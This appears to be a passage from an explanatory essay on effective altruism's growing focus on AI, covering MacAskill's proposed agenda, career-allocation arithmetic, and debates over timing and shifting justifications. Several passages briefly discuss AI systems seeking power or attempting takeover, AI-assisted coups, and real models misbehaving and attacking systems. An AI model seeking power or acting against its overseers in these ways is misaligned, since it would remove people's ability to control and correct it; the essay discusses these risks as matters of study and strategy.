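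The case for returning to global health and animal welfare is that the evidence is better and feedback comes faster. It appeals to people who doubt that anyone can steer AI. MacAskill doesn't want the movement to abandon these causes, but he thinks people working on them should take AI seriously too, for example by asking how its benefits could reach the world's poor.

His own proposal is for effective altruism to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. Besides AI safety and the older causes, he lists:

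- the character of AI systems, their welfare, and their economic and political rights
- persuasion by AI and the damage it could do to public reasoning
- AI that helps people reason, make decisions and coordinate
- coups that use AI, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any sudden takeover
- the governance of space
- s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale
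- macrostrategy, or research on the overall picture

He suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on such areas for now, rising to 30% or more.

MacAskill thinks these problems are together at least as important as technical alignment and biosecurity, and that far fewer people work on them. Training programmes already bring a stream of people into AI safety. Companies pay some beginners around $1 million a year, including shares, so a lot of safety research will happen without altruists. But hardly anyone is training to prevent AI-assisted coups. He also believes the new areas especially need people who care about scale, change their minds quickly and will make personal sacrifices.

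Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 people work on AI safety and 30 on AI-assisted coups, and that progress in each field depends on the logarithm of the number of people. One more person would then add about 100 times as much progress to the smaller field. Even if work on coups were only a tenth as important and tractable overall, that person would do ten times as much good there. But if only one newcomer in 20 found a useful way to contribute, compared with nearly everyone in AI safety, an extra person would on average do about half as much good in the smaller field. MacAskill concedes that the new areas can't yet absorb many people. He expects most of those interested to follow other careers for now and switch later, as happened in AI safety around 2014.

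One example of such work is shaping the character of AI systems. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared this to choosing the personality of the whole world's workforce, since AI systems may come to advise heads of state, run armies and design weapons. The choices include what a model should do when a user asks for help seizing power. A handful of people at a few companies currently make these choices, so an outsider with a good idea might have to persuade only a few people.

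An AI's character could also affect whether it tries to take over. A model that prefers a guaranteed small gain to a gamble on a large one might offer people a deal instead of trying to seize power, even if its goals were wrong. Some misaligned goals would also lead to better futures than others, an idea similar to training better successors in case alignment fails. But MacAskill takes seriously the argument that an AI with no vision of a good world would be safer because it would have no reason to seek power. He replies that such a model might pick up an arbitrary goal in training, and says only evidence can settle the question. If he is wrong, some work on character could raise the risk of takeover.

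MacAskill admits he is unusually interested in these areas, and he works at Forethought, which studies them. He says people who think takeover is much more likely than he does agree, to varying degrees, that these areas matter.

### Too far or too late?

Some members think the movement has shifted too far toward AI. Students who first hear about effective altruism through AI may never compare causes. Members who work on other problems have complained that they get less from the community than they did in 2022. Others worried that 80,000 Hours would lose credibility if AI stalled. Arden Koehler, who works there, agreed that there were "some concerning signs" of people in AI safety losing sight of the wider good, but she had also met some who questioned whether the field's usual plans were best for the world.

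Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects more fundamentally to how rich effective altruists and their sympathisers at Anthropic have become. Moving their money from AI to malaria would not remove his objection, which is about who has power.

Other people think the movement acted too slowly. One forum user suspected that fear for the movement's reputation had held back its work on AI. The head of AI grants at Coefficient Giving writes that those who took short timelines seriously look increasingly correct. A late start is hard to make up for if there is a limit to how fast organisations can grow. A research group that started with ten people in 2024 and doubled every year would have 160 by 2028, while the same group starting in 2026 would have 40.

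However, earlier funding might not have achieved much. If Berger is right that weak models limited useful experiments until about 2025, a billion dollars in 2018 would have funded a lot of speculation. Spending it on training people would have been more useful, since Open Philanthropy's small early grants to MATS now look like some of the best it made. But Berger chose that example because it succeeded, and chief executives rarely mention unsuccessful early grants in their letters.

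### Have the reasons drifted?

Interest in AI can stay constant while the reasons for it change. Garfinkel compared this "justification drift" to a car's check-engine light, which is a reason to look for a fault but doesn't prove there is one. AI is fun to discuss, and nobody can observe the distant future to check whether the work is succeeding, so effective altruists could easily keep believing in the cause for bad reasons.

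| Year | Prominent reasons for working on AI | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A single system leaps ahead and pursues a badly chosen goal | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and earlier essays, based largely on thought experiments |
| 2018 | Accidents, war between great powers, and lock-in | Deep learning, plus new research on the safety of real systems |
| 2022 | Lock-in of values, and AI making this the most important century | Mostly new arguments |
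| 2026 | Agents that learn to seek power, AI that automates research, and problems beyond takeover | Rapid progress, misbehaviour by real models, and growth of the safety field |

People moved away from the paperclip story because machine learning turned out to work differently from how the story described AI. That should also have made them less confident until they had a better argument. Garfinkel found in 2018 that people in the field gave various reasons for prioritizing AI safety, many of them unpublished. This is roughly what one would expect if some had kept the conclusion after giving up the original argument for it.

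By 2022 Karnofsky and MacAskill had made lock-in much more prominent. Of the changes in priorities, this one had the least new evidence behind it. Garfinkel had already discussed lock-in and found few historical examples, and no discovery about AI had since shown that institutions could last for millions of years. Philosophical arguments can still be good reasons to change one's mind.

The reasons given in 2026 have much more evidence behind them. Models have attacked real systems, and capabilities have grown faster than many experts predicted. 80,000 Hours now starts its case from the economy instead of from a runaway machine. It argues that AI could replace human labour, including research on AI itself, and change society within decades or less. MacAskill's list is wider partly because of success in making AI safety less neglected.

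Members in the survey rated AI more highly in 2024 than in 2022, but their agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Some may now care about AI because they expect it to affect their own lives, which would be a sensible change of reasons if the danger is only a few years away. People who rated AI highly were still much more likely than others to endorse longtermism.

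Interest in AI has also changed. AI's share of Coefficient Giving's grants rose from about 5% to about a third, and much of the growth in dollars came after models improved. Berger changed his mind against his earlier inclination, which is hard to explain as motivated reasoning about a favourite cause. 80,000 Hours fits Garfinkel's description better, because AI has been at the top of its list since 2016 while the arguments and evidence changed, though it may have been right early. But nearly all the new evidence is about how fast AI is improving and how it misbehaves, and much less is about whether an extra dollar makes the future better.

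People can guard against drift by deciding in advance what would change their minds. 80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that its strategy was going wrong, but set a fairly high threshold for changing course. A forum user, untanglerfish, proposed a public commitment to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. MacAskill treats his focus on AI as a five-year plan, because he would expect progress to slow if huge investment failed to produce better-than-human AI within a decade. These tests would reveal a mistake about timing but not one about leverage, since AI could arrive on schedule and safety work could still have changed very little.
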